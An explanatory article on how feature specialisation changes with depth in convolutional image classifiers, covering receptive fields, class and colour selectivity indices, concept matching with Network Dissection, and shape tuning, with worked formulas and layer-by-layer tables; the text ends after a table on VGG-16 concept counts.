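# How feature specialisation changes with depth in convolutional image classifiers

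## Layers, units and four meanings of specialisation

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes an image's pixels and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "tabby cat". It computes in layers, each working on the output of the layer before. Each layer has between a few dozen and a couple of thousand units, and each unit is a small learned filter that the network applies at every position of the image. Units near the input mostly respond to edges and colours, while many units near the output respond to dog faces, wheels or whole keyboards. Roughly speaking, units grow more specialised with depth, but "specialised" can mean at least four things, and the measurements of them do not all follow the same curve from input to output.

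### One image through VGG-16

VGG-16 is the easiest standard network to follow because it is a plain stack with almost no variety in its parts. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced it as one of several networks that differ almost only in depth.

Suppose the input is a photograph of a zebra, 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the input has three channels. The first convolutional layer, conv1_1, has 64 filters, each a block of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. To apply a filter at one position, the network multiplies the 27 numbers in the 3 × 3 patch there by the 27 weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. If the result is negative, the network replaces it with zero, a step known as ReLU (for rectified linear unit). The response of unit $j$ at position $p$ is therefore

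$$a_j(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_{c}\sum_{\delta} w_{j,c,\delta}\, x_c(p+\delta)\Big)$$

where $x_c$ is channel $c$ of the layer's input, $\delta$ runs over the nine positions of the patch, and $w$ and $b$ are the learned weights and bias. Repeating this at every position gives a 224 × 224 grid of responses, and that grid is the unit's output channel, also called its feature map.

The next layer, conv1_2, does the same with those 64 grids in place of the three colours, so each of its filters has 576 weights. A filter in the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, has 4,608. Anyone can print a conv1_1 filter as a tiny colour picture. Later filters apply their weights to the outputs of other units, so it is not easy to tell from the weights what a unit responds to.

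Max pooling follows conv1_2. It keeps only the largest response in each 2 × 2 square, which halves the height and width of every grid. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, with a pooling step after each block, and the number of units per layer rises from 64 to 512 as the grids shrink. After the fifth pooling step, the zebra image has become 512 grids of 7 × 7, or 25,088 numbers. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every number from the previous layer, turn these into 4,096 numbers, then 4,096 again, then 1,000 scores, one per class. Finally, the softmax converts the scores $z$ into probabilities: $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$.

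Training runs many times through about 1.3 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. After each batch, it shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that makes the correct classes more probable. This procedure does not assign a role to any particular unit.

### How much of the image a unit covers

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect its response at one position. For conv1_1 that is the 3 × 3 patch itself. For later layers the width $r$ in pixels follows from a simple recursion:

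$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + (k-1) \times S$$

Here $k$ is the width of the layer's filter or pooling window, and $S$ is the product of the strides of all earlier layers, a stride being the number of positions a filter or window moves at each step. Starting from a single pixel, conv1_1 gives 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 and conv1_2 gives 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Simonyan and Zisserman state the same figure for two stacked 3 × 3 layers, and 7 for three. The first pooling step adds one pixel (r = 6) and has a stride of 2, so from there on every step counts double, and conv2_1 reaches 6 + 2 × 2 = 10. Carrying this through the whole stack gives:

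| Layer of VGG-16 | Grid size | Units | S | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 224 × 224 | 64 | 1 | 3 |
| conv1_2 | 224 × 224 | 64 | 1 | 5 |
| conv2_2 | 112 × 112 | 128 | 2 | 14 |
| conv3_3 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 | 40 |
| conv4_3 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 | 92 |
| conv5_3 | 14 × 14 | 512 | 16 | 196 |

Pooling accounts for most of the growth in receptive field size. A 3 × 3 filter adds 2 pixels to the receptive field's width in the first block and 32 in the fifth.

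Some of the change with depth therefore follows from the size of the receptive field. No conv1_1 unit could detect a dog's face, since only a 3×3 patch of pixels affects it. At conv3_3 the field is wide enough for an eye or a patch of fur, and at conv5_3 it covers most of the picture. But the receptive field is only an upper limit, so a conv5_3 unit can still respond to something small.

### Other networks and their layer names

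AlexNet, from 2012, is the oldest of three more networks that recur in this literature. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper) reports that it has 650,000 neurons, counting every position of every channel separately. Its convolutional layers have 1,376 units if each filter counts as one.

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. Most of the network consists of nine "Inception modules". Each module runs 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters and a pooling branch in parallel, so units in the same module can have receptive fields of different sizes. The module then joins the branches' outputs. Module 3a, for example, has 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256 output channels.

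*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the residual network ResNet-50. Its blocks compute $y = F(x) + x$, where a few convolutions produce $F(x)$ and a shortcut connection adds the block's input $x$ channel by channel. Within a stage, a unit in one block therefore partly repeats the signal of the same-numbered unit in the previous block, so the layer where a feature appears is less clearly defined than in VGG-16. By the end of the stage conv4_x, the receptive field given by the recursion above is already wider than the 224-pixel image.

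| Network | Layers, from input to output | Units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | conv1 to conv5 | 96, 256, 384, 384, 256 |
| VGG-16 | conv1_1 to conv5_3 | 64, 128, 256, 512, 512 (by block) |
| GoogLeNet / InceptionV1 | two plain convolutions, then 3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a, 5b | 64, 192, then 256, 480, 512, 512, 512, 528, 832, 832, 1,024 |
| ResNet-50 | conv1, then conv2_x to conv5_x (3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks) | 64, then 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 (block outputs) |

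The names vary with the software. In PyTorch, a common programming library, the four ResNet stages are named layer1 to layer4, and many studies of InceptionV1 write mixed3a for 3a.

Layer numbers are not comparable across networks. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) studies VGG-M, a smaller relative of VGG-16. VGG-M has five convolutional layers, with receptive fields 7, 27, 75, 107 and 139 pixels wide. Its third layer's receptive fields are thus 75 pixels wide, compared with 10 pixels for the third convolutional layer of VGG-16.

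### Where the picture of edges, textures, parts and objects came from

Since nobody can print a late filter and look at it, researchers needed some other way to find out what late units respond to. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, searched for the input that activates a unit most. With the trained weights $\theta$ fixed, they looked for

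$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, and fixing the norm of $x$ at $\rho$ keeps the search from simply turning up the contrast. They began with random pixels and moved the image step by step along the gradient. Most of nine random starts ended at roughly the same pattern, which surprised them. On patches of natural images, one of their two networks showed edge-like filters in its first layer and corner detectors, among other things, in its second and third.

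These networks were a deep belief net and a stack of autoencoders, not convolutional classifiers, and they were trained without labels on 28 × 28 images of digits and 12 × 12 patches of photographs. On 20 × 20 patches, the search no longer converged on a single answer. Later work applied the idea to convolutional classifiers, beginning with *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added new forms of regularisation, which constrains the search to make the resulting pictures more recognisable.

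The familiar sequence comes mainly from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They trained an eight-layer network modelled on AlexNet and, for a random subset of units in layers 2 to 5, found the nine strongest responses in the ImageNet validation images. They then traced each response back to the pixels that produced it by setting every other activation in the layer to zero and running the network's operations in reverse. They put each pooled value back where the maximum had been, applied the ReLU again, and filtered with transposed copies of the learned filters.

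Layer 2 showed corners and combinations of edge and colour, and layer 3 showed textures such as mesh, along with text. Layer 4 showed dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 showed whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. To test whether the projections pointed to the right part of the image, they slid a grey square over a picture. A unit's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region in the projection. One test image gives some reason for caution, because the strongest layer-5 unit responded to human faces while the classifier's answer depended on the dog.

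*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) identifies the main weakness of such studies, which is that the people who invent a visualisation method usually also interpret the pictures. Zeiler and Fergus described examples without counting how many units in each layer fitted the description, so their figures don't show whether the typical late unit is more specialised than the typical early one or whether the best examples are just more striking.

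*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) supports the outline of the sequence at the level of whole layers. It examined ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier with 350 million parameters, and three vision transformers. Mahaut and Baroni grouped images by edge density, colour warmth and texture, then measured how often an image's ten nearest neighbours in a layer shared one of its groups. In early layers the share was above 48% for every model, against 15.2% by chance. In late layers it fell markedly for ConvNeXt and for the one transformer trained to classify, but stayed high for the two transformers with other training objectives. The loss of simple visual information in late layers thus seems to come with training for classification, whatever the architecture.

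The choice of layer therefore matters when inspecting a network. Someone who searches the last layers for signs that a classifier uses background colour may find little, although earlier layers hold that information. Studying only early units will reveal little about how the network distinguishes a dog from a wolf.

### Four things "specialised" can mean

Class selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to its preferred class than to the other classes. Measuring it requires only the dataset's class labels.

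Concept alignment is how well the image regions that activate a unit match the regions labelled with a named concept, such as "grass" or "leg". Measuring it requires a separate set of images with such labels, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled in *Network Dissection*.

A unit is predictable if a person who has studied examples of what activates it can tell which new images will also activate it.

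Monosemanticity means that a unit responds to one coherent feature. A polysemantic unit responds to several apparently unrelated features. One proposed explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

A hypothetical unit in a middle layer of VGG-16 that responds only to parallel stripes would be monosemantic, and a person who had seen nine of the images that activate it most strongly could probably predict its responses well. Its class selectivity would still be low, because zebras, tigers, deckchairs and striped shirts would all activate it. If zebras were the only striped things in the dataset, its class selectivity would be high with the same weights. Concept alignment also depends on something outside the network, namely the list of concepts used to measure it. The unit may score well if the list includes "striped",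 but otherwise it will not appear to detect anything in particular.

If the same unit also responds to dogs' noses, it is polysemantic, but people may still predict its responses quite well when the example images include both stripes and noses. If the nine images that activate it most strongly all happen to show stripes, people will take it for a pure stripe detector and wrongly predict that it won't respond to noses.

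Such gaps also occur in real networks. Bau and colleagues studied the first layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and raters agreed on an interpretation for 57 of its 96 units. For those units, a second group of raters accepted the human-written description 82% of the time but the automatic concept label only 37% of the time, because the list of available concepts had too few colours and textures to match what people saw.

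Zeiler and Fergus found another case in layer 5. The nine image patches that most activated one unit showed different objects and seemed to have little in common, but the projections back to the pixels highlighted the grass behind those objects. Someone who saw only the patches might well have called the unit polysemantic. Averaging the patches, as Rafegas and colleagues do to visualise a unit, would probably not have helped either, because their average blurs when the patches vary a lot.

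## Class and colour selectivity of single units by layer

Class selectivity is the easiest of the four properties to measure. Record a unit's response to every image and average the responses within each class. Call the highest of these averages $\mu_{\max}$, and let $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ be the average over all images from the other classes. The class selectivity index is

$$\text{index} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

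Responses after a ReLU are never negative, so the index runs from 0, when the unit responds equally to all classes, to 1, when only the preferred class activates it. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ gives $(r-1)/(r+1)$ with $r = \mu_{\max}/\mu_{\text{rest}}$, so the index depends only on the ratio of the two averages. A unit that responds three times as strongly to its preferred class as to the rest scores 0.5, and one that responds 19 times as strongly scores 0.9.

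A convolutional unit produces a grid of responses, so applying the formula requires either reducing the grid to one number, such as the maximum, or treating each position as a separate unit. Studies differ in this choice and in whether they use all images or only those that activate the unit most. Comparing layers within one study is therefore safer than comparing percentages between studies.

### Colour and class in VGG-M

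Rafegas and colleagues examined all 1,888 convolutional units of VGG-M, and for each unit they used only the 100 image crops that activate it most. To get their class index, they divide each response by the unit's highest response, which gives crop $j$ a weight $w_j$ between 0 and 1. They then compute the share $f_c$ of each class $c$ in the total weight, and count the smallest number of classes, $M$, whose shares add up to a chosen threshold:

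$$f_c = \frac{\sum_{j \in c} w_j}{\sum_{j} w_j}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of crops, 100. The reported results use a threshold of 1, so every class that occurs among the crops counts and the weights have no effect. $M$ is then the number of different classes among the crops. A unit whose crops all come from one class scores 1. If a unit's crops were drawn at random from 1,000 equally common classes, they would come from about 95 different classes, and the unit would score about 0.05.

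This way of counting can give very different units the same score. A unit with 81 ladybird crops and 19 crops from 19 other classes and a unit with five crops from each of 20 classes both have $M = 20$ and score 0.81.

The colour index starts from the weighted average of the 100 crops. Rafegas and colleagues plot the average image's pixels in a colour space with one axis for intensity and the others for colour, and find the direction $\mathbf{v}$ along which the pixels vary most. Pixels on which the crops agree count for more. The index is the angle $\theta$ between $\mathbf{v}$ and the intensity axis $\mathbf{b}$, as a fraction of a right angle:

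$$\alpha = \frac{\theta}{90^\circ}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{|\mathbf{v}|\,|\mathbf{b}|}$$

A black-and-white edge varies along the intensity axis and scores near 0 on the index, while a red patch on an equally bright green ground scores near 1. The index measures preference for particular colours. A unit that responded to any vivid colour would score low, because its crops would have many different colours and their average would be greyish.

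| Layer of VGG-M | Units | Colour-selective | Class-selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 40% | none |
| conv2 | 256 | 30% | almost none |
| conv3 | 512 | about 20% | 5% "quite" selective, a few close to 1 |
| conv4 | 512 | about 20% | more than in conv3 |
| conv5 | 512 | about 20% | over 50% above 0.6; 20% high |

Some units are exceptions to the trend, such as one in conv2 that is selective for digital clocks. Rafegas and colleagues report similar results for two related networks, VGG-F and VGG-S.

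The class column depends a good deal on the chosen threshold. A score of 0.6 allows 40 different classes among the 100 crops, and only a fifth of conv5 units had fewer than 20. Forty classes is still a strong concentration compared with the 95 in a random draw, but few people would call such a unit specialised for a class.

The share of colour-selective units halves between conv1 and conv3, but their number rises from about 38 to about 100 because the layers get larger. Colour also remains important to the network as a whole. On a subset of ImageNet images, the network's top answer was wrong for 27.50% of images in colour and 51.12% in greyscale. Some of that increase may be due to the greyscale images being unlike the colour images used in training.

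*Color spaces emerging from deep convolutional networks* (Rafegas and Vanrell, 2016) had already found that colour selectivity declines with depth. *Color Representation in CNNs* (Rafegas and Vanrell, 2017) gives a clearer picture of what late units do with colour. It describes opponent colours in the earliest stage, a finer sampling of hues beyond the first layer, and a strong entanglement of colour with shape in deeper layers. For example, one conv4 unit in VGG-M responds to red mushrooms, so it is colour-selective but far more specialised than a conv1 unit that responds to any patch of red.

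Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, extended the measurement to CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. They measured how much activation each unit of its ResNet-like image encoder loses when the 100 image patches that activate it most are turned grey. The distribution over layers resembled that of object classifiers, with a slightly lower share of colour-selective units. They then replaced the classes in the formula for $f_c$ with colour names and used pictures of colour words printed in various colours. Many early units responded to a colour itself, while units that responded to one particular colour word, whatever its ink, became more common with depth. Selectivity for a label like "red" can therefore rise or fall with depth, depending on whether the label refers to the hue or the printed word.

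### Categories that are not among the training labels

ImageNet has no class for faces or written words, so these categories give some idea of how selective units are for categories the network was not trained to predict.

In *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks*, Lu and Wang (2025) borrowed a procedure from brain imaging that locates face-selective regions by comparing responses to faces with responses to other things. They showed 240 images to ResNet-50 and to a version of CLIP with the same convolutional backbone, using 40 images each of faces, bodies, scenes, words, scrambled scenes and scrambled words. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other five groups (p < 0.05 for each). They repeated the test at 17 layers and treated every position of every channel as a separate unit.

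| Last convolutional layer | Faces | Bodies | Scenes | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.20% | 1.80% | 0.81% | 1.34% |
| CLIP | 3.78% | 2.50% | 5.98% | 2.69% |

Lu and Wang state in their abstract that the proportion of selective units increases across layers, but in their layer-by-layer results ResNet-50's share rose at first and then declined in late layers, most sharply for scenes, while CLIP kept a higher share to the end. They also computed the ratio index for the selective units, using the preferred category instead of the preferred class. ResNet-50 scored higher than CLIP on this index in many layers, so CLIP's selective units, though more numerous, had weaker preferences.

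Lu and Wang attribute the difference to learning from language, which is plausible because captions often mention scenes, while ImageNet's classes are mostly animals and objects. But the two networks were also trained on very different images, about 1.3 million for ResNet-50 and 400 million for CLIP, and comparing only these two networks can't separate the effect of language from that of the images. Also, when each position is counted as a separate unit, a unit near the centre of the grid may count as face-selective partly because the faces are in the middle of the photographs.

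Results for VGG-16 are slightly different. Malakhova (2018), in *Representation of categories in filters of deep neural networks*, collected images of faces, cars, dogs and "i-see-face" objects, such as clouds or household objects that look like faces. She took the maximum of each unit's activation grid, rescaled it from 0 to 1 over the dataset, and defined selectivity as the fraction of the unit's total activation that came from one category. Units for cars and face-like objects were already common in early layers. Most units for real faces were in the fully connected layers, and the last few convolutional layers had substantial numbers of category-specific units. Dog units outnumbered face units, as expected for a dataset with so many dog breeds.

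Malakhova's percentages are hard to use because the threshold for calling a unit selective was 0.01. By the formula as written, a unit with no preference would score about 0.25 on each of four equally large categories. Her observation about car-selective units in early layers is more useful. She suggests that pictures of cars differ from the others in their simple image statistics. If so, an early unit can be selective for the car category without detecting anything recognisable as a car.

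### Curved outlines in the middle layers

In conv3 of VGG-M, only a fifth of units are selective for colour and only a twentieth for class. The rest may be selective for features that the colour and class indices don't measure.

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested AlexNet for a property that has nothing to do with either colour or class. In V4, a middle stage of the primate visual system, many neurons respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. Earlier experimenters had established this with 51 simple shapes at up to eight rotations, 362 stimuli in all. Pospisil and colleagues showed the same stimuli, in white on black, to the network and recorded 22,096 units, including those of the fully connected layers. They described each unit's preference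 as a product of two bell curves, one over curvature $c$ and one over angular position $a$ around the centre of the shape:

$$G(c, a) = \exp\left(-\frac{(c-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(a-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)$$

The parameters $\mu_c$ and $\mu_a$ give the preferred curvature and position, and the two $\sigma$ values determine how sharply the response falls off around them. The correlation $r$ between the model's predictions and the unit's responses to the 362 stimuli measures the fit.

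The model fitted many units well. Unit 113 of conv2, for example, reached $r = 0.78$ with a preference for a sharp point at the upper left. When Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of units fell below 0.07, so the model doesn't fit arbitrary responses well. In an AlexNet with random weights, only 14% of units exceeded 0.5, and none reached the highest values of the trained network.

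The fit improved only modestly with depth, but translation invariance improved a great deal. A translation-invariant unit stays selective for the same shapes when they move within its receptive field. When the shapes were shifted 13 pixels to the left, the overall response of unit 113 in conv2 was still 87% of the maximum, but its responses had almost no correlation with those at the centre because it was now responding to different shapes. Photographs that activated it strongly contained lines at one orientation. Another conv2 unit responded as strongly to the lines and textures of a bedspread as to the edge of an object. The typical unit matched or exceeded V4 neurons in translation invariance only from conv5 onwards.

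Pospisil and colleagues then applied Zeiler and Fergus's projection method to the ten units in each layer that most resembled V4 neurons. In conv2, these units responded to orientations and textures. From conv3 to conv5, they more often responded to parts of an object's outline. One conv3 unit responded to the rounded lower edge of light objects, particularly dog paws, and one conv5 unit responded to upward-pointing tips such as wolves' ears and church steeples.

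Neither index would identify the unit for ears and steeples as a specialist in pointed tips. The images it responds to come from several classes, and it showed the same preference with white shapes on black, so it doesn't depend on a particular colour. However, the ten units were chosen for their good fit, so they don't represent their layer. Shape also explains less of the units' responses closer to the output. For these best-fitting units, the best photograph produced about twice the response of the best simple shape in conv2 to conv4, and more than eight times as much in the output layer.

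### Whether selective units are object detectors

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested whether units with a high class selectivity index are object detectors. They recorded the responses of 233 units in AlexNet's conv5 and about 5,000 units in the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7 to the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. The mean index was 0.491 in conv5, 0.844 in fc6 and 0.848 in fc7.

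Unit 1199 of fc6 is a poor detector of monarch butterflies, although its index is 0.92 and 59 of the 60 images that activate it most are monarchs. The dataset contains 1,241 monarch images, so a threshold that only those 60 images exceed detects about 5% of the monarchs, and 72 monarch images don't activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also found the threshold that maximises the hit rate minus the false positive rate. The difference there was high, at 0.82, but more than 99% of the images above the threshold were not monarchs.

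They call that last figure a false-alarm rate, which can mislead because it is the share of the unit's positive responses that are wrong. The share of non-monarch images that pass the threshold is at most 18%, since the hit rate is at most 1 and exceeds this share by 0.82. The two numbers differ so much because monarchs make up less than 0.2% of the images.

An example with round numbers makes this easier to follow. Take 50 images from each of 1,000 classes, and a unit that is either on or off. It is on for 40 of the 50 images of its own class and for 2% of the other 49,950, which is 999 images. Its precision, the share of its "on" responses that are correct, is

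$$\frac{40}{40 + 999} \approx 3.8\%$$

Its class averages are 0.8 and 0.02, so its index is

$$\frac{0.8 - 0.02}{0.8 + 0.02} \approx 0.95$$

With ten classes instead of 1,000, the same unit would be on for only 9 images of other classes, so its precision would be 82%, while its index would still be 0.95. The rarity of the class strongly affects precision but has little effect on the index.

The index also fails to distinguish scattered errors from systematic ones. Suppose a unit were on for 40 images of each of 26 dog breeds and for nothing else. Its index for any one breed would again be 0.95, though "dog unit" would be a better description. Gale and colleagues found signs of this ambiguity throughout AlexNet. The mean indices for units' second-best classes were 0.464, 0.821 and 0.831, barely below those for their best classes. One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws,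 and orangutans were the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly.

Other networks gave similar results. Gale and colleagues examined units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection, which matches units to named concepts, had labelled as bus detectors. The test set had 100,000 images, 300 of them of buses. No unit had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most, and several had none.

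None of the hidden units that Gale and colleagues tested could serve as a classifier on its own, which settles the question of the name. Their specialisation may still matter to the network, which never relies on one unit alone. When the on-off unit above comes on, the probability of its class rises from 0.1% to 3.8%, which is the unit's precision. This multiplies the odds of 1 to 999 by 0.8/0.02 = 40. If two more units gave independent evidence of the same strength, the odds would be 64,000 to 999, or a probability of about 98%. Real units overlap in what they respond to, so their combined evidence is weaker than this, but a layer with hundreds of them still has plenty to combine. By the same measure, the VGG-16 unit with 53 buses among its top 100 images is quite informative, since a random hundred would contain 0.3 on average.

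Gale and colleagues concede part of this. They say the butterfly unit responds to features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes, and they cite an ablation study in which removing the most selective units tended to harm performance most on the corresponding classes.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured the use of units more directly by estimating how much each channel of ResNet-50 adds to or subtracts from the score of the winning class, for 50,000 images. They then trained a small network to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together. The activity of these groups correlated better with the ImageNet classes than the activity of single channels did. For the class "black widow", zeroing 2% of a layer's channels, chosen from the two most relevant groups, greatly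 reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Class information is thus concentrated in a small set of channels, but a single channel is usually too small a unit to analyse alone.

### Why part of the late rise is built in

The class selectivity index rises with depth in VGG-M and AlexNet, so late units are more specialised for classes. Some of this rise is expected, because the networks were trained to predict those classes. Training pushes each output unit to respond only to its own class, so the index should be high in the output layer, and the highest value that Gale and colleagues found there in AlexNet was 0.991. Hidden layers close to the output feed these units through only a few sets of weights, so some of the class structure should appear there too. If ImageNet's labels had been "mostly red", "mostly green" and so on, the same index would probably have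 been high much earlier in the network.

Melander and colleagues found that contributions grew sparser with depth, so fewer channels accounted for each decision in late layers. These contributions have the same limitation. The search for groups did not use the labels either, but it still depended on the class because it used contributions to the winning class's score.

Another part of the rise may come from how the index is calculated. A unit with class averages of 3 and 2 scores 0.2. If its bias drops by 1.5 and all its responses stay positive, the averages become 1.5 and 0.5 and the score rises to 0.5, although the unit separates the classes just as well. A unit that outputs zero for most images also has a small $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ and hence a high index. AlexNet's butterfly unit outputs exactly zero for about 83% of the images. Gale and colleagues constructed an extreme case, in which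 a unit that responds to only one image in the whole dataset gets the maximum score of 1.

The measure $d'$, from signal detection theory, avoids the problem with the bias. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* uses it in the form

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}|}{\text{mean}(\sigma_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{out}})}$$

where $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ are the mean and spread of the responses to the category, and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ those of the responses to everything else. Subtracting a constant from all responses leaves $d'$ unchanged.

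AlexNet's jump from 0.491 in conv5 to 0.844 in fc6 may overstate the change. Gale and colleagues generated images that strongly activate each unit and asked people whether the images showed a recognisable object, animal or place. Conv5 and fc6 differed little on this test. At least 80% of viewers said yes for 4.3% of conv5 units and 3.1% of fc6 units, compared with 59.3% of output-layer units.

Category selectivity can arise without training on labels. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* looked for units selective for objects such as beds and chairs in conv5 of an AlexNet with random weights, using images matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* found that a simple classifier could tell faces from other images better than chance using just one face-selective unit of an untrained network, but not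 using one non-selective unit. The percentage of selective units in a trained network's late layers should therefore be compared with the percentage in the same network before training, which may well be above zero.

The late rise in class selectivity is still informative, because the training objective doesn't strictly imply it. Training only requires that the classes be separable from the layer as a whole, so a network could in principle spread each class over hundreds of units that each have a low selectivity index. ImageNet networks nevertheless develop many units with a clear class preference. Experiments that penalise the index during training are a better way to find out whether a network needs such units.

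Categories outside the training labels are the fairer test of the effect of depth itself, and the evidence from them is mixed. Malakhova's face units in VGG-16 lay mostly near the output. In ResNet-50, Lu and Wang's selective units for faces, bodies, scenes and words became more common with depth and then rarer. Faces often appear with ImageNet objects such as hats and sunglasses, which may be why a classifier keeps face units. Scenes show the steepest decline in ResNet-50 and the largest surplus in CLIP, as one would expect if late units mostly keep the distinctions that the network's training task requires.

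## Matching units to named concepts by layer

Concept alignment can reveal units for things that many classes share, such as grass or legs. Bau and colleagues measured it with Network Dissection, which names each unit after the concept it matches best. Broadly as expected, colours and textures dominated AlexNet's early layers and objects became common in late ones. How steep this rise looks depends a good deal on the method, which favours late units over early ones.

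### From a grid of responses to a label

Network Dissection takes its concepts from Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), a dataset that merges five existing ones and has more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts.

| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Parts | 234 | 854 |
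| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |

The category counts add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to whole images. Every pixel also has one of eleven colour names, which a program assigned.

For each unit $k$, Network Dissection records the response at every position in every Broden image and finds the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of these responses exceed. It then enlarges each grid of responses to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between neighbouring grid positions. The pixels where the enlarged grid reaches $T_k$ form the unit's active region, $M_k(x)$. The last step compares this region with $L_c(x)$, the region of image $x$ labelled with concept $c$:

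$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose a unit is active on 500 pixels, a concept covers 1,500, and 100 pixels belong to both. The intersection over union (IoU) is 100/1,900, or 0.053. A unit counts as a detector of a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, so this one passes even though four fifths of its active pixels fall outside the concept. A unit that passes for several concepts is matched to the one with the highest IoU. The number of unique detectors in a layer is the number of different concepts its units match, so ten units matched to "dog" count once.

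The sums cover only images that have at least one label from the concept's category. Otherwise, a unit that detects stripes would score lower for responding to striped shirts in images without texture labels. But the rule also excludes the unit's responses to anything else in those images, so mistaken responses there don't lower its score.

### AlexNet from conv1 to conv5

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human descriptions for an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Three people each wrote a short phrase for every unit after seeing the image patches that activate it most. Other raters then judged whether the chosen phrase was valid, and a unit with an accepted phrase counted as interpretable. In an extended version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017)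 sorted the interpretable units by type. The table gives each type as a share of all units in the layer, with counts in brackets, because the layers differ in width.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable | 59% (57) | 49% (126) | 64% (247) | 67% (258) | 76% (194) |
| Colour | 38% (36) | 18% (45) | 11% (44) | 5% (19) | 5% (12) |
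| Texture | 20% (19) | 21% (53) | 17% (64) | 19% (72) | 9% (23) |
| Material | 0% (0) | 1% (2) | 1% (2) | 2% (9) | 3% (8) |
| Part | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 3% (13) | 4% (17) | 6% (16) |
| Object | 2% (2) | 9% (22) | 28% (109) | 33% (127) | 45% (114) |
| Scene | 0% (0) | 2% (4) | 4% (15) | 4% (14) | 8% (21) |

Counts of units are misleading on their own because the layers differ in size. Conv5 has fewer object units than conv4, but their share of the layer rises from a third to almost half. Colour units increase in number from conv1 to conv2, while their share halves.

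The kind of concept changes far more than the share of interpretable units, which dips at conv2 and ends only 17 percentage points above its starting value. Objects already outnumber textures in conv3, and parts never exceed 6%. The low share of parts may be partly due to wording, since a unit for dogs' heads counts as an object unit if a person describes it as "dogs".

### Steeper curves in VGG-16 and ResNet-34

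In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a revised version of the method to a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes from Places365, a later collection with 365 kinds of scene. They replaced the human labels with the output of a segmentation network, which assigns concepts to pixels, and set the threshold to keep the top 1% of responses. The counts below show how many different concepts were matched with an IoU of at least 0.04.

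| Layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

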